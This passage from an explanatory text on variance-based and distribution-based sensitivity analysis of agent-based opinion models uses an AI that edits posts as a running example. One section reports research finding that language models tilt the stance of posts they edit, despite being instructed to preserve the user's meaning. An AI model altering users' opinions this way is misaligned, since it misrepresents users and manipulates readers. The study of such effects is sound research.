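For the AI share, this row contributes 0.28 × (0.63 − 0.18) = 0.126 to Saltelli's average and (0.18 − 0.63)² / 2 = 0.101 to Jansen's. The true averages are $3/144$, or 0.021, and $4/144$, or 0.028, so a single row gives a very rough estimate. If we treat the variance as known, the typical error with 1,000 random rows is about 0.05 for a first-order index and 0.03 for a total-order index. Ten thousand rows reduce these errors to about 0.016 and 0.010.

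Estimating the indices requires $N(k+2)$ runs, because there are $k + 2$ matrices with $N$ rows each. With 1,000 rows, two inputs take 4,000 runs and ten inputs take 12,000. A modeller who wants only the total-order indices can leave out the runs for $B$, which reduces the total to $N(k+1)$. Larédo and Tran (2020) give this figure in *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* and warn that the usual estimators can fail if the model itself is random.

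Many other formulas estimate the same indices. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight for the total-order index. The results of earlier comparisons had depended on which test function and how many runs the researchers chose, so Puy and colleagues made such choices at random. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate.

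Estimates can also violate constraints that the true indices satisfy as shares of variance. An input's true total-order index is never smaller than its first-order index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that the two formulas above do not guarantee this for the estimates. True indices are also never negative, but Ciampaglia (2011), in *A Bounded Confidence Approach to Understanding User Participation in Peer Production*, obtained some slightly negative first-order estimates, which he attributed to estimation error and to inputs with almost no effect.

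Ciampaglia's model is an early application of Sobol indices to bounded confidence. Users of a site like Wikipedia edit pages, and both users and pages have a position between 0 and 1, which could represent a style of writing. An edit succeeds if the two positions are within the confidence bound of each other, and it then draws them together. Users whose edits often fail leave sooner. Of ten inputs, only two had a total index above 3% for the average time that users stay: the confidence bound and the expected stay of a user whose edits all succeed. Readers need to check what "total" means in such results, because Ciampaglia's formula for his "total interaction index" adds up only the interactions, but he later subtracts the first-order index from it to find the interactions, which makes sense only if it includes the first-order effect.

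A more recent example, *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), models the spread of AI-generated data between datasets and AI models as an epidemic. The analysis has six inputs and 512 rows, and its output is $R_0$, which in epidemiology is the number of new infections that one infection causes at the start of an epidemic.

| Index | $\gamma_D$ | $\beta_D$ | $\gamma_M$ | $\beta_M$ | $\mu_M$ | $\mu_D$ |
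|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.220 | 0.175 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Total-order | 0.324 | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.204 | 0.032 | 0.022 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.95, so interactions account for about 5% of the variance. The last two inputs, the rates at which models and datasets turn over, have total-order indices below 0.04, so a modeller could hold both constant and lose little of the variance. The order of the top two inputs is less certain, because their first-order indices differ by 0.024, which could be sampling error with only 512 rows.

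### An AI that edits people's posts

The calculation for $Y = as$ covers only one round, but people who read an AI-edited post then write posts of their own. The model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which an AI alters the messages people exchange, makes it possible to follow the effect beyond that round.

They first measured whether language models change the opinions in posts they edit. Nine models from five families drafted posts from written arguments or improved existing posts from Twitter, on 13 topics such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models were instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five automatic classifiers jointly scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the edited post's score minus the original's.

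Google's small open model gemma-3-12b-it shifted the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. Most of the other language models showed similar patterns. The opinions models expressed when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with their bias in editing. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts towards "against".

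These figures exclude edited posts that switched sides on the issue, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common on some topics. After Gemma edited posts about feminism, the classifiers scored 61% of those originally against it as in favour, but only 0.4% of those originally in favour as against. The classifiers matched the human labels on the Twitter posts about 87% of the time, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with human readers. As a check, they told the model to support conservative or liberal views, and its biases moved in the expected directions.

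A platform can also influence such a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the AI model Grok, on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most claims agreed with the post and 4% opposed it. They then removed X's four guidelines for the feature one at a time. Without the guideline that asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference between the two sets of posts was no longer statistically significant.

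### From one round to the long run

To study what happens when people keep reading edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues put the AI into the anchored rule as a filter. In the linear case, each message moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the AI's position $p$. Suppose that everyone has the same susceptibility $s$ and that the AI edits everyone's posts. If $w_t$ is the weight of the AI's position in people's opinions after $t$ rounds, then $w_0 = 0$ and:

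$$w_{t+1} = as + (1-a)\,s\,w_t$$

The first term is the AI's direct influence through the latest edits. The second is its indirect influence, since the friends who write the posts have already absorbed some of the AI's position in earlier rounds. With $a = 0.1$ and $s = 0.8$, the weight is 0.08 after one round, 0.138 after two and 0.179 after three. It stops growing when $w_{t+1} = w_t$, which gives:

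$$w_\infty = \frac{as}{1 - (1-a)\,s}$$

In the example, the AI's weight is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. The rest of the weight remains with people's initial opinions. The shape of the network affects whose initial opinions count most, but not the AI's weight.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift in opinion with what they call the one-off bias, the average amount by which the AI would alter posts that express people's initial opinions. If the average initial opinion is 0.4 and the AI's position is 0.9, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The average opinion eventually rises by 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.14, nearly three times as much. The exact ratio is $s/(1-(1-a)s)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $(1-a)s > 1-s$. This result requires everyone to have the same total influence on others, as when friends influence each other equally.

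The researchers also ran simulations without these simplifications. They used a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, estimated the filter from gemma's actual edits, and let only some users adopt the AI. With 60% adopting it, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when people were less attached to their initial opinions, and largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority. The opinions and their changes were simulated, so measuring the effect itself would take a large study of users on a platform.

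### How the ranking of causes changes

Tsirtsis and colleagues did not calculate Sobol indices, but their equilibrium is simple enough to do so by hand. Let $a$ and $s$ again be independent and uniform from 0 to 1, and let the output be the long-run weight $w_\infty$. Averaging over one input at a time gives:

$$E(w_\infty \mid s) = 1 + \frac{(1-s)\ln(1-s)}{s}, \qquad E(w_\infty \mid a) = \frac{a\,(a - 1 - \ln a)}{(1-a)^2}$$

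The overall mean is $2 - \pi^2/6$, or about 0.355, and the variance is about 0.084. The average for a given $s$ has a variance of about 0.066, which is 78% of the total. The average for a given $a$ has a variance of about 0.014, which is 17%. The table also includes the second round, where the integrals are again elementary.

| Output | Susceptibility alone | AI share alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
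| AI's weight after one round | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| AI's weight after two rounds | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| AI's weight in the long run | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The two inputs are equally important after one round, but in the long run susceptibility accounts for more than four times as much variance as the AI share. This is because people pass the AI's influence on to each other, and do so more when they are more susceptible. If $s$ is close to 1, even a small AI share eventually brings people close to the AI's position. If $s$ is low, their initial opinions limit the AI's weight however much it edits. A researcher should therefore measure both inputs equally well to predict the effect of a single exposure, but start with susceptibility to predict the eventual effect. These shares of variance would change with other ranges for $a$ and $s$, or with another updating rule.

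An input that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on the output. If a platform stops editing posts, $a$ is 0 and the AI's weight is 0 at every level of susceptibility. At $s = 0.8$, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the long-run weight from 0 to 0.29, while raising $a$ further to 1 increases the weight only to 0.8. The AI share has a low index partly because it makes the greatest difference near 0, and most of its range lies above those values.

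The ranking changes again if the output is the size and direction of the shift in opinions. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI's position $p$ is also uncertain, with any value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The shift is then the AI's weight times $(p - 0.5)$.

| Input | First-order, one round | Total-order, one round | First-order, long run | Total-order, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's position | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
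| Susceptibility | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| AI share | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |

Susceptibility and the AI share now have first-order indices of exactly zero, because upward and downward shifts cancel out when averaged over the AI's possible positions. A modeller who looked only at these indices would fix both inputs and lose variation that the total-order indices capture. The AI's position, which the earlier calculations left out, is now the most important input, and it is also the one that X's guideline appears to have influenced.

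## Why sensitivity analysis is harder for agent-based models

The Sobol indices for $Y = as$ were easy to calculate because the same inputs always gave the same output, the inputs were independent, and a formula replaced the simulation. Agent-based models rarely meet all three conditions, and thorough analyses of them are rare. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, cite a survey of two modelling journals in which at least 76% of the papers from 2009 and 2010 had no serious sensitivity analysis. In another survey of papers, on simulated food supply chains, 28% had no sensitivity analysis, 68% had a basic one, and 4% had a more systematic one. The problem extends beyond agent-based models. A 2019 audit by Andrea Saltelli and his co-authors, which Borgonovo and colleagues also cite, found that researchers in several disciplines either omit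 sensitivity analysis or do it unsystematically.

### Randomness

Most agent-based models use random numbers, for example to decide who meets whom, so two runs with identical inputs can end differently. If $X$ stands for all the inputs together, the output variance has two parts:

$$V(Y) = V\bigl[E(Y \mid X)\bigr] + E\bigl[V(Y \mid X)\bigr]$$

The output of an agent-based model varies partly because its inputs vary and partly because of chance. The usual estimators of sensitivity can mix up the two. For example, Jansen's formula for the total-order index compares two runs that differ in one input and attributes the whole difference in output to that input. If the runs also use different random numbers, part of that difference is due to chance.

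Suppose the output is $as$ plus a random term with the same variance as $as$, and the modeller also varies a third input that has no effect. The table shows the indices that the estimators approach as the number of rows grows.

| Index | No randomness | One run per set of inputs | Average of ten runs per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, AI share | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Total-order, AI share | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
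| Total-order, input with no effect | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With one run per set, the useless input seems to account for half the variance. Averaging repeated runs reduces this error, as does starting both runs of each comparison from the same random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. With a shared seed, changing an input that has no effect leaves the two runs identical, so its index is zero. Sharing a seed works less well if changing an input also changes the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

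Repetitions use up runs that could have tested new inputs. With $T$ runs in total and $R$ repetitions per set of inputs, the error variance of the overall average output is

$$\frac{R \, V\bigl[E(Y \mid X)\bigr] + E\bigl[V(Y \mid X)\bigr]}{T}$$

This is smallest when $R = 1$, so for estimating an overall average, a new set of inputs is always more useful than a repetition. Repetitions are necessary for measuring how much chance contributes, which takes at least two runs per set, and when the output is itself a probability, such as the probability of consensus. A few repetitions can show whether more are needed. For a regression analysis of one model of agents that harvest food, researchers used 1,000 sets of inputs with five repetitions each. Chance contributed only 0.88% of the variance, so they saw no need for more repetitions. They used none for their Sobol indices, following the usual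 practice of testing as many different sets of inputs as possible.

### Outputs with two peaks

When an output's distribution has two peaks, its average may describe hardly any of the runs, and an input can change the kind of outcome without changing that average. Suppose a low setting of an input always produces two camps with a gap of 0.3, while a high setting produces either consensus (a gap of 0) or a gap of 0.6 with equal probability. The average gap is 0.3 at both settings, so the input's first-order index is zero. Averaging many repetitions at each setting hides the input's effect, because the settings differ only in how the gap varies between runs.

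Bazyleva, Garibay and Roy, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis using Polynomial Chaos Expansion on the Grassmann Manifold*, note that outputs with several peaks or extreme values are common in agent-based models and that variance-based indices describe them poorly. Distribution-based measures compare whole distributions instead. One of these is PAWN, by Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener, which works as follows:

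1. Run the model with many random sets of inputs and calculate $F(y)$, the fraction of runs with an output of at most $y$.
2. Divide the range of one input into slices, and calculate the same fraction separately for the runs in each slice.
3. For each slice $I$, find the largest difference between the two curves, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

$$KS(I) = \max_y \bigl| F(y) - F(y \mid X_i \in I) \bigr|$$

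4. Summarize the distances for all slices, for example by their median or maximum.

In the example, if both settings are equally common, a quarter of all runs have a gap of 0, half have a gap of 0.3 and a quarter have a gap of 0.6. No runs have a gap of 0 at the low setting, and half do at the high setting, so both fractions differ from the overall fraction by 0.25. The cumulative distributions differ by no more than this at any gap, so the PAWN index is 0.25, and the method detects an input that the first-order index misses.

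PAWN indices are not shares of variance, so they do not add up to 1, and they do not separate an input's own effect from its interactions. They can miss an interaction completely. If a population reaches consensus exactly when $a$ and $s$ are both above 0.5 or both below it, half the runs reach consensus in every slice of $a$ and in every slice of $s$, so both PAWN indices are zero, although both total-order indices are 1.

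Another approach is to sort the runs by the pattern they produce. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, did this with a model of tumour growth. They summarized each run as a list of numbers, such as the count of each type of cell over time, compressed the lists, and used an algorithm to group similar ones. If an input's values differ between the groups, that input helps determine the pattern. With ten inputs, the method identified four typical patterns and four influential inputs, and its results were similar to those from Sobol indices. Unlike Sobol indices, it also showed which input values lead to which pattern. However, Rohr and Nardini varied only two inputs at a time in this analysis, so it could not reveal interactions among three or more.

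### Correlated inputs

People who are easily influenced by an AI may also use it more, in which case $a$ and $s$ are correlated. The output variance then no longer splits into separate contributions from each input. Suppose the shift in a person's opinion is the sum of two normally distributed inputs with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each input has a first-order index of 0.90 but a total-order index of only 0.10, because knowing one input leaves little uncertainty about the other. A modeller who relied on the total-order indices might fix both inputs, which would remove all the variation in the opinion shift.

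Shapley effects avoid this problem. They take their name from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed a rule for dividing the gains of cooperation among the participants. Imagine learning the true values of the inputs one after another and crediting each input with the variance that learning it removes on average. An input that comes early gets credit for information it shares with later ones, so the method averages the credit over all possible orders. With $k$ inputs, and $u$ for any group of inputs that does not contain $X_i$, the Shapley effect is:

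$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{u} \binom{k-1}{|u|}^{-1} \frac{V\bigl[E(Y \mid X_u, X_i)\bigr] - V\bigl[E(Y \mid X_u)\bigr]}{V(Y)}$$

Shapley effects always add up to 1. With two inputs, each input's effect is the average of its first-order and total-order indices, so both inputs in the example have an effect of 0.50.

Shapley effects can be misleading when inputs are correlated. If the shift in opinion depends only on the first input, the second still gets a Shapley effect of 0.32 because it is correlated with the first. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to measure, since data on the second input would reduce the uncertainty, but it doesn't mean that changing the second input would change anyone's opinion. The method also takes a lot of computation, because ten inputs form 1,024 groups, including the empty one, although researchers can use a random sample of the orders.

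Correlation between inputs sometimes changes the size of the Sobol' indices but not their ranking. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) gives the example $1.5X_1 + 1.25X_2 + X_3$, with the same correlation between every pair of inputs. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, the total-order index of $X_1$ falls from 0.47 to 0.16. The other two indices fall by the same proportion, so $X_1$ still accounts for 47% of the sum of the three.

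### The number of runs

Sobol indices for ten inputs take 12,000 runs with 1,000 rows, and 120,000 if each set of inputs needs ten repetitions. Morris screening is a cheaper way to find the inputs that matter least. From a random starting point, the modeller changes each input once by a step $\Delta$ and calculates its elementary effect:

$$EE_i = \frac{f(\ldots, X_i + \Delta, \ldots) - f(\ldots, X_i, \ldots)}{\Delta}$$

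The modeller repeats this from several starting points, then calculates the average size of each input's effects and their standard deviation. With 20 starting points, ten inputs take 20 × 11 = 220 runs. An input whose effects are all close to zero is a candidate for holding at a fixed value.

For $Y = as$, the elementary effect of $a$ equals $s$, so it averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The standard deviation shows that the effect of $a$ varies, but it would also be positive if $a$ had a nonlinear effect and did not interact with other inputs. Rohr and Nardini warn that Morris screening can mislead when inputs interact, so it is safer for shortening a list of inputs than for ranking those that remain.

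A statistical surrogate is a simple formula that a researcher fits to a limited number of runs and then uses instead of the model. One type, the polynomial chaos expansion, adds up terms that are uncorrelated under the assumed input distributions, which makes the Sobol indices easy to calculate. For $a$ and $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$as = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr) + \bigl(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\bigl(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

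The last three terms have variances of $3/144$, $3/144$ and $1/144$, so their shares are again $3/7$, $3/7$ and $1/7$. A researcher who knew the output had this form could find its four coefficients from four runs.

Real models need many more terms. A third-degree polynomial in ten inputs has 286 coefficients. Polynomials are also smooth, so they fit badly if the output jumps, as when a population switches from consensus to division. The indices describe the surrogate, so they are reliable only if it closely fits runs that the researcher did not use to build it.

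Another problem is that most analyses cover only a model's final state. Bazyleva and colleagues addressed this with a surrogate, compressing the entire course of each run into a few numbers and fitting polynomials to them. Timing can matter a great deal in opinion models. In the earlier example of an AI that edits posts, the ranking of the inputs changed between the first round and the long run.

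### The assumed ranges

Every index depends on the input ranges and distributions the modeller chose. The table shows this for $Y = as$, with all values in each range equally likely.

| Range of $a$ | Range of $s$ | $a$ alone | $s$ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
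| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Narrowing $s$ to 0.4–0.6 raises the first-order index of $a$ from 0.43 to 0.95, although the model is the same. Narrowing a range does not always change the indices. In the last row, $a$ has a fifth of its original range, but every output is also a fifth of what it was, so the shares of variance stay the same. An index therefore measures how much an input matters given the modeller's assumptions, and a published ranking is of little use without the input ranges used to compute it.

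The sensitivity results in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, the model of AI-generated data with six inputs and 512 rows, depend strongly on the input ranges. The rate at which AI text contaminates datasets, $\beta_D$, has the second-highest index. The analysis varies it from 0.10 to 0.70, but the paper's estimate from data has a confidence interval of 0.201 to 0.231, a twentieth as wide. If $\beta_D$ varied only within that interval and the other ranges stayed the same, its first-order index would fall from about 0.24 to about 0.002. The finding that contamination keeps spreading ($R_0 > 1$) in 98.2% of the sampled cases also depends on the ranges.

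The analysis also treats the contamination rate $\beta_D$ as independent of $\gamma_D$, the rate at which people detect and remove AI text, even though $\gamma_D$ has the highest index and the paper uses it to estimate $\beta_D$. The estimate adds $\gamma_D$ and another rate to the observed growth of AI text, so a higher removal rate implies a higher contamination rate for the same growth. With the other inputs at baseline, raising $\gamma_D$ from 0.02 to 0.25 divides $R_0$ by 2.6 if $\beta_D$ stays the same, but only by 1.6 if $\beta_D$ follows the paper's formula. Uncertainty about $\gamma_D$ may thus matter less than its index suggests, although a new policy that removed more AI text would still have the larger effect.

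Because $R_0$ comes from a formula, this analysis involves no randomness. The formula assumes that all datasets and AI models mix evenly, and the analysis leaves that assumption fixed. The paper tests it separately with an agent-based simulation, which matches the equations closely in a dense network ($R^2$ of about 0.97) but poorly when a fifth of the AI models have ten times the traffic of the rest ($R^2 = 0.29$).

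Hart and Gremaud developed a test of how much total-order indices depend on the assumed input distributions, which doesn't require running the model again. Their method divides the input space into boxes, each containing at least 50 existing runs. For each box, it estimates whether making those inputs more likely would raise or lower an index. It then shifts probability towards the boxes that change the index most and recalculates all the indices by reweighting the existing runs. If the indices barely change, the modeller can rely on them. If they change but keep their relative sizes, only the ranking is reliable. If two inputs swap ranks, the modeller cannot say which matters more.

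They applied the method to the Lorenz system, a simple model of air currents, with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs were clearly the most influential, but it was uncertain which of them mattered more. Another was unimportant under every distribution tested. The result can depend on how the method draws the boxes. In a second version of the example, no box boundary divided the range of one input. This allowed only tiny shifts in probability, so the indices looked more robust than they were.

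The method also tests only moderate changes. In another example, the largest shift that kept the estimates accurate gave the most favoured boxes about twice the weight of the least favoured. Narrowing $s$ to 0.4–0.6 is a much larger change, because it gives no weight to four fifths of the range. A modeller who doubts the ranges should therefore still recalculate the indices with other ranges.

### Three methods applied to one model

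The harvesting model mentioned above shows how much the choice of method can matter. Its agents move around a grid, eat food that regrows and spreads to neighbouring squares, and reproduce or die depending on their energy. The model has 15 inputs, and its output is the average number of agents between steps 500 and 1,000.

| Method | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Varying one factor at a time | 1,650 | The population can die out at some values of 11 inputs |
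| Regression | 5,000 | A straight-line formula explains about 45% of the variance |
| Sobol indices | 17,000 | First-order indices add up to 0.46 |

Varying one input at a time showed how each affects the population. If food doesn't spread at all, empty squares never refill and the agents die out. If it spreads too easily, the number of agents swings more and more widely until it reaches zero. Between these extremes, chance can determine whether the agents survive. With a spreading rate of 0.15, some of 10,000 runs with identical inputs ended in extinction, while others settled at around 100 agents. Yet chance contributed less than 1% of the variance across the whole range of inputs.

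Regression struggled with these jumps. Even a polynomial with 606 coefficients explained only 70% of the variance.

The Sobol indices showed that interactions caused more than half of the variance, which varying one factor at a time cannot show. But they did not reveal the extinctions. The energy required for harvesting had a high index, but this could not show whether it killed off populations or changed the size of surviving ones. Plots of one factor at a time showed that it did both. A few very large populations also had a disproportionate influence, with 14 of 1,000 sampled sets of inputs producing a quarter of the variance. Even with 17,000 runs, many indices were imprecise, and some confidence intervals included impossible negative values.

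The choice of input ranges also affected this analysis. When runs could start with up to 1,000 agents, almost 90% ended in extinction, so the researchers lowered the maximum to 400 to get enough surviving populations to analyse.

The researchers recommended starting by varying one factor at a time. This is consistent with the limitations described in the previous section, because plots of one factor at a time can still show what kind of change an input causes near the chosen starting values. Only a global method can show how much of the total variation an input causes together with the others.

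### Values and opinions

*An Exploration of Drivers of Opinion Dynamics*, by Weinans, Steinmann and colleagues, follows that advice and combines PAWN with one-factor-at-a-time tests. Its model has 100 agents. Each has an opinion, which can change quickly, and a value, a deeper disposition that slowly approaches the average of its contacts' values. Agents move towards the opinions of contacts with similar values and away from those of contacts with different values. They can also break links with agents who disagree with them and form links with agents who agree. A temperature parameter determines how readily agents adopt a random opinion that fits badly with their contacts' opinions.

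Each run ends in consensus, polarization, or co-existence, where a wide range of opinions persists without separate camps. Weinans and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets of inputs, ran each ten times, and used the fraction of runs that ended in each state as the output. With ten runs, each fraction has a typical error of up to 0.16. The table gives the PAWN indices.

| Input | Consensus | Co-existence | Polarization |
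|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Agents who may change their opinion per step | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Maximum number of contacts | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Probability of making or breaking a link | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Distance in opinion at which links may break | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Distance in values at which attraction becomes repulsion | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Distance in opinion within which links may form | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
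| Attempts to form a link per step | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Speed at which values change | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Agents who may change their values per step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Temperature has the highest index for all three states, but the index does not show whether higher temperatures make a state more or less likely. Varying temperature alone showed that polarization is most likely at low temperatures, consensus peaks at 0.5, and co-existence becomes dominant at higher temperatures. Weinans and colleagues suggest that moderate randomness lets agents leave isolated groups and reconnect with others. Plots of pairs of inputs also showed an interaction between temperature and the number of contacts agents can have, with polarization persisting at higher temperatures when more contacts are allowed.

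The lowest indices may be indistinguishable from zero. With ten slices of 1,000 samples each, an input with no effect would still get an index of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 by chance. The indices for both inputs that control how fast values change are in that range. This fits poorly with one of the paper's explanations, that stable links favour consensus because they give values time to converge, since we would then expect the speed of convergence to matter too.

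The analysis kept the number of agents at 100 and did not vary the rules for how opinions and values change. It therefore ranks the causes of polarization only for populations that follow these rules.

### Inputs that are not numbers

Borgonovo and colleagues designed a protocol for including such rules in a sensitivity analysis. The modeller first lists the parameters, procedures (such as how agents behave), and other assumptions that could be changed. High-level principles stay fixed, because changing them would create a different model. Next, the modeller chooses a goal, such as testing whether a result is robust, finding the most influential elements, detecting interactions, or determining the direction of an effect. For the first three goals, the modeller changes elements in combination and divides the resulting change in output into individual effects and interactions. This works for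 rules as well as numbers, because the settings need only be distinct and don't have to lie on a scale. For the fourth goal, the modeller plots how the output changes when one element changes, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

They applied the protocol to the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of disorganized decision-making. Participants, problems, solutions and opportunities to make a choice move around a grid, and a decision is possible when the right ones happen to meet. Participants may solve a problem, make a decision that solves nothing because no problem is present, or remain stuck until the problem leaves with a passing opportunity. In one version anyone can take part in any decision, while in another a hierarchy restricts who may decide what. An analysis of the parameters alone would have missed the most influential element, which was not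 a parameter.

An opinion model shows how a rule can also change which parameter matters most. Maciel and Martins (2019), in *Ideologically Motivated Biases in a Multiple Issues Opinion Model*, simulated people with opinions on up to ten issues. When one person hears another's opinion on an issue, they move up to halfway towards it, depending on how much they trust the speaker. Trust falls with distance, and the model has three versions of what distance means:

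- the difference between the two people's opinions on that issue
- the difference between their average opinions on all issues
- the difference between the listener's average opinion and the speaker's opinion on that issue

Maciel and Martins calculated Sobol indices for each version, varying six inputs: the number of issues (1 to 10), initial trust (0.1 to 0.99), the share of people who never change their mind on one issue (0 to 0.1), population size (500 to 5,000), random noise in opinions (up to 0.1), and people's uncertainty (0.01 to 0.5). Greater uncertainty makes people more open to distant opinions.

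Uncertainty was the most important input for the spread of people's average opinions in all three versions. The second output was how much people differ in the consistency of their own opinions across issues. For this output, uncertainty mattered most in the first version, but in the other two it mattered little and noise mattered most. Population size and the share of stubborn people made no visible difference to either output, though that share never exceeded 10%.

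The range used for the uncertainty parameter probably affected its ranking, because plots showed that its exact value hardly mattered above about 0.1, and most of the range lies above that point. In all three versions of the model, anyone can meet anyone else, and people never move away from an opinion they hear. The sensitivity indices therefore cannot show whether noise or uncertainty would matter most in a sparse network, or if people did move away from some opinions.

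## Treating the updating rule as an uncertain input

A sensitivity analysis that uses the same updating rule in every run attributes none of the variance to the rule, no matter how much the result depends on it.

Suppose an AI holds a fixed position and supplies a share $a$ of everyone's social input, and the output is the AI's long-run weight in people's opinions. Under plain averaging, this weight is 1 for every $a$ above 0, so a modeller who varied $a$ would find no variance and might call the result robust. Under averaging with an anchor, the weight depends on $a$ and on susceptibility $s$, and susceptibility alone accounts for 78% of the variance, as calculated earlier. Switching from the plain rule to the anchored one lowers the AI's average weight from 1 to 0.355, but analysing either rule separately would not show this.

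Hydrologists have the same problem, because they often have several rival formulas for one process, such as recharge, the rain that reaches the groundwater. Dai and Ye (2015) warned that parameters that seem important in a single model may not be important to the processes it is supposed to simulate. In *Process interactions can change process ranking in a coupled complex system*, Yang, Ye and colleagues built eight groundwater models by combining two formulas each for recharge, geology and snowmelt. Snowmelt was the most important process and recharge the least in one model, while the order was reversed in another. Guides to sensitivity analysis often leave such choices out. For example, *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) considers only fixed inputs that are single numbers.

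### A switch between rules

The simplest remedy is to number the rules and draw a number for each run, along with values of $a$ and $s$. Baroni and Tarantola (2014), in *A General Probabilistic Framework for uncertainty and global sensitivity analysis*, similarly treated the way a model of water in soil divides the soil into layers as one uncertain input, alongside weather data, crop parameters, soil properties and measurements. The standard estimators of Sobol indices still work, because they use only the model's outputs. With three inputs (rule, $a$ and $s$) and 1,000 rows, the analysis takes 5,000 runs.

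Let $M$ be the rule, $q_m$ the probability of drawing rule $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ the mean and variance of the output under that rule. With $\mu$ for the overall mean, the variance splits into two parts:

$$V(Y) = \underbrace{\sum_m q_m (\mu_m - \mu)^2}_{\text{between rules}} + \underbrace{\sum_m q_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{within rules}}$$

The between-rule part measures how far the rules' average predictions are from each other. The within-rule part is the variance that the parameters cause once the rule is fixed. Dividing the between-rule part by $V(Y)$ gives the rule's first-order index.

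### Three rules for the same AI

The third rule in the example is bounded confidence, with the AI's position beyond everyone's bound. Nobody listens to the AI, so its weight is 0. With $a$ and $s$ again uniform from 0 to 1, the three rules give:

| Updating rule | Average long-run weight of the AI | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 0 |
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.355 | 0.084 |
| Bounded confidence, AI out of range | 0 | 0 |

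If each rule has a probability of one third, the overall mean is 0.452. The between-rule variance is $(1 + 0.355^2 + 0)/3 - 0.452^2$, or about 0.171, and the within-rule variance is 0.084/3 = 0.028. The rule therefore accounts for 0.171/0.199, or about 86%, of the variance, so learning the correct rule would remove that share on average. The 86% is not the probability that any particular prediction is an artifact.

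| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Updating rule | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Susceptibility | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| AI share | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Within the anchored model, the AI share had a total-order index of 0.22. The index falls to 0.03 when the updating rule is also uncertain, because under the other two rules the AI's weight is the same for every share above 0.

The third case is deliberately extreme because it assumes that nobody ever comes within range of the AI. Suppose instead that everyone starts at 0.2, the AI is at 0.9, and the confidence bound is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI is within range if the bound is at least 0.7, and it then draws everyone to its position. Its weight is therefore 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the weight has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21. With the three rules still equally weighted, the updating rule's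 share of the variance falls from 86% to 51%.

### Process sensitivity indices

Much of that fall comes from how the variance is classified. In the extreme version, the rule itself placed the AI out of range. In the milder version, whether the AI is out of range depends on the confidence bound, which counts as a parameter, so some of the variance previously attributed to the rule is now attributed to the parameters.

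Dai, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *A new process sensitivity index to identify important system processes*, avoid this by grouping each formula with its own parameters. For a process $K$ with rival models $M_K$ and their parameters $\theta_K$, the first-order process sensitivity index is:

$$PS_K = \frac{V\bigl[E(Y \mid M_K, \theta_K)\bigr]}{V(Y)}$$

Yang and colleagues added a total-order version, in which $\sim K$ stands for all processes except $K$:

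$$PS_{TK} = \frac{E\bigl[V(Y \mid M_{\sim K}, \theta_{\sim K})\bigr]}{V(Y)}$$

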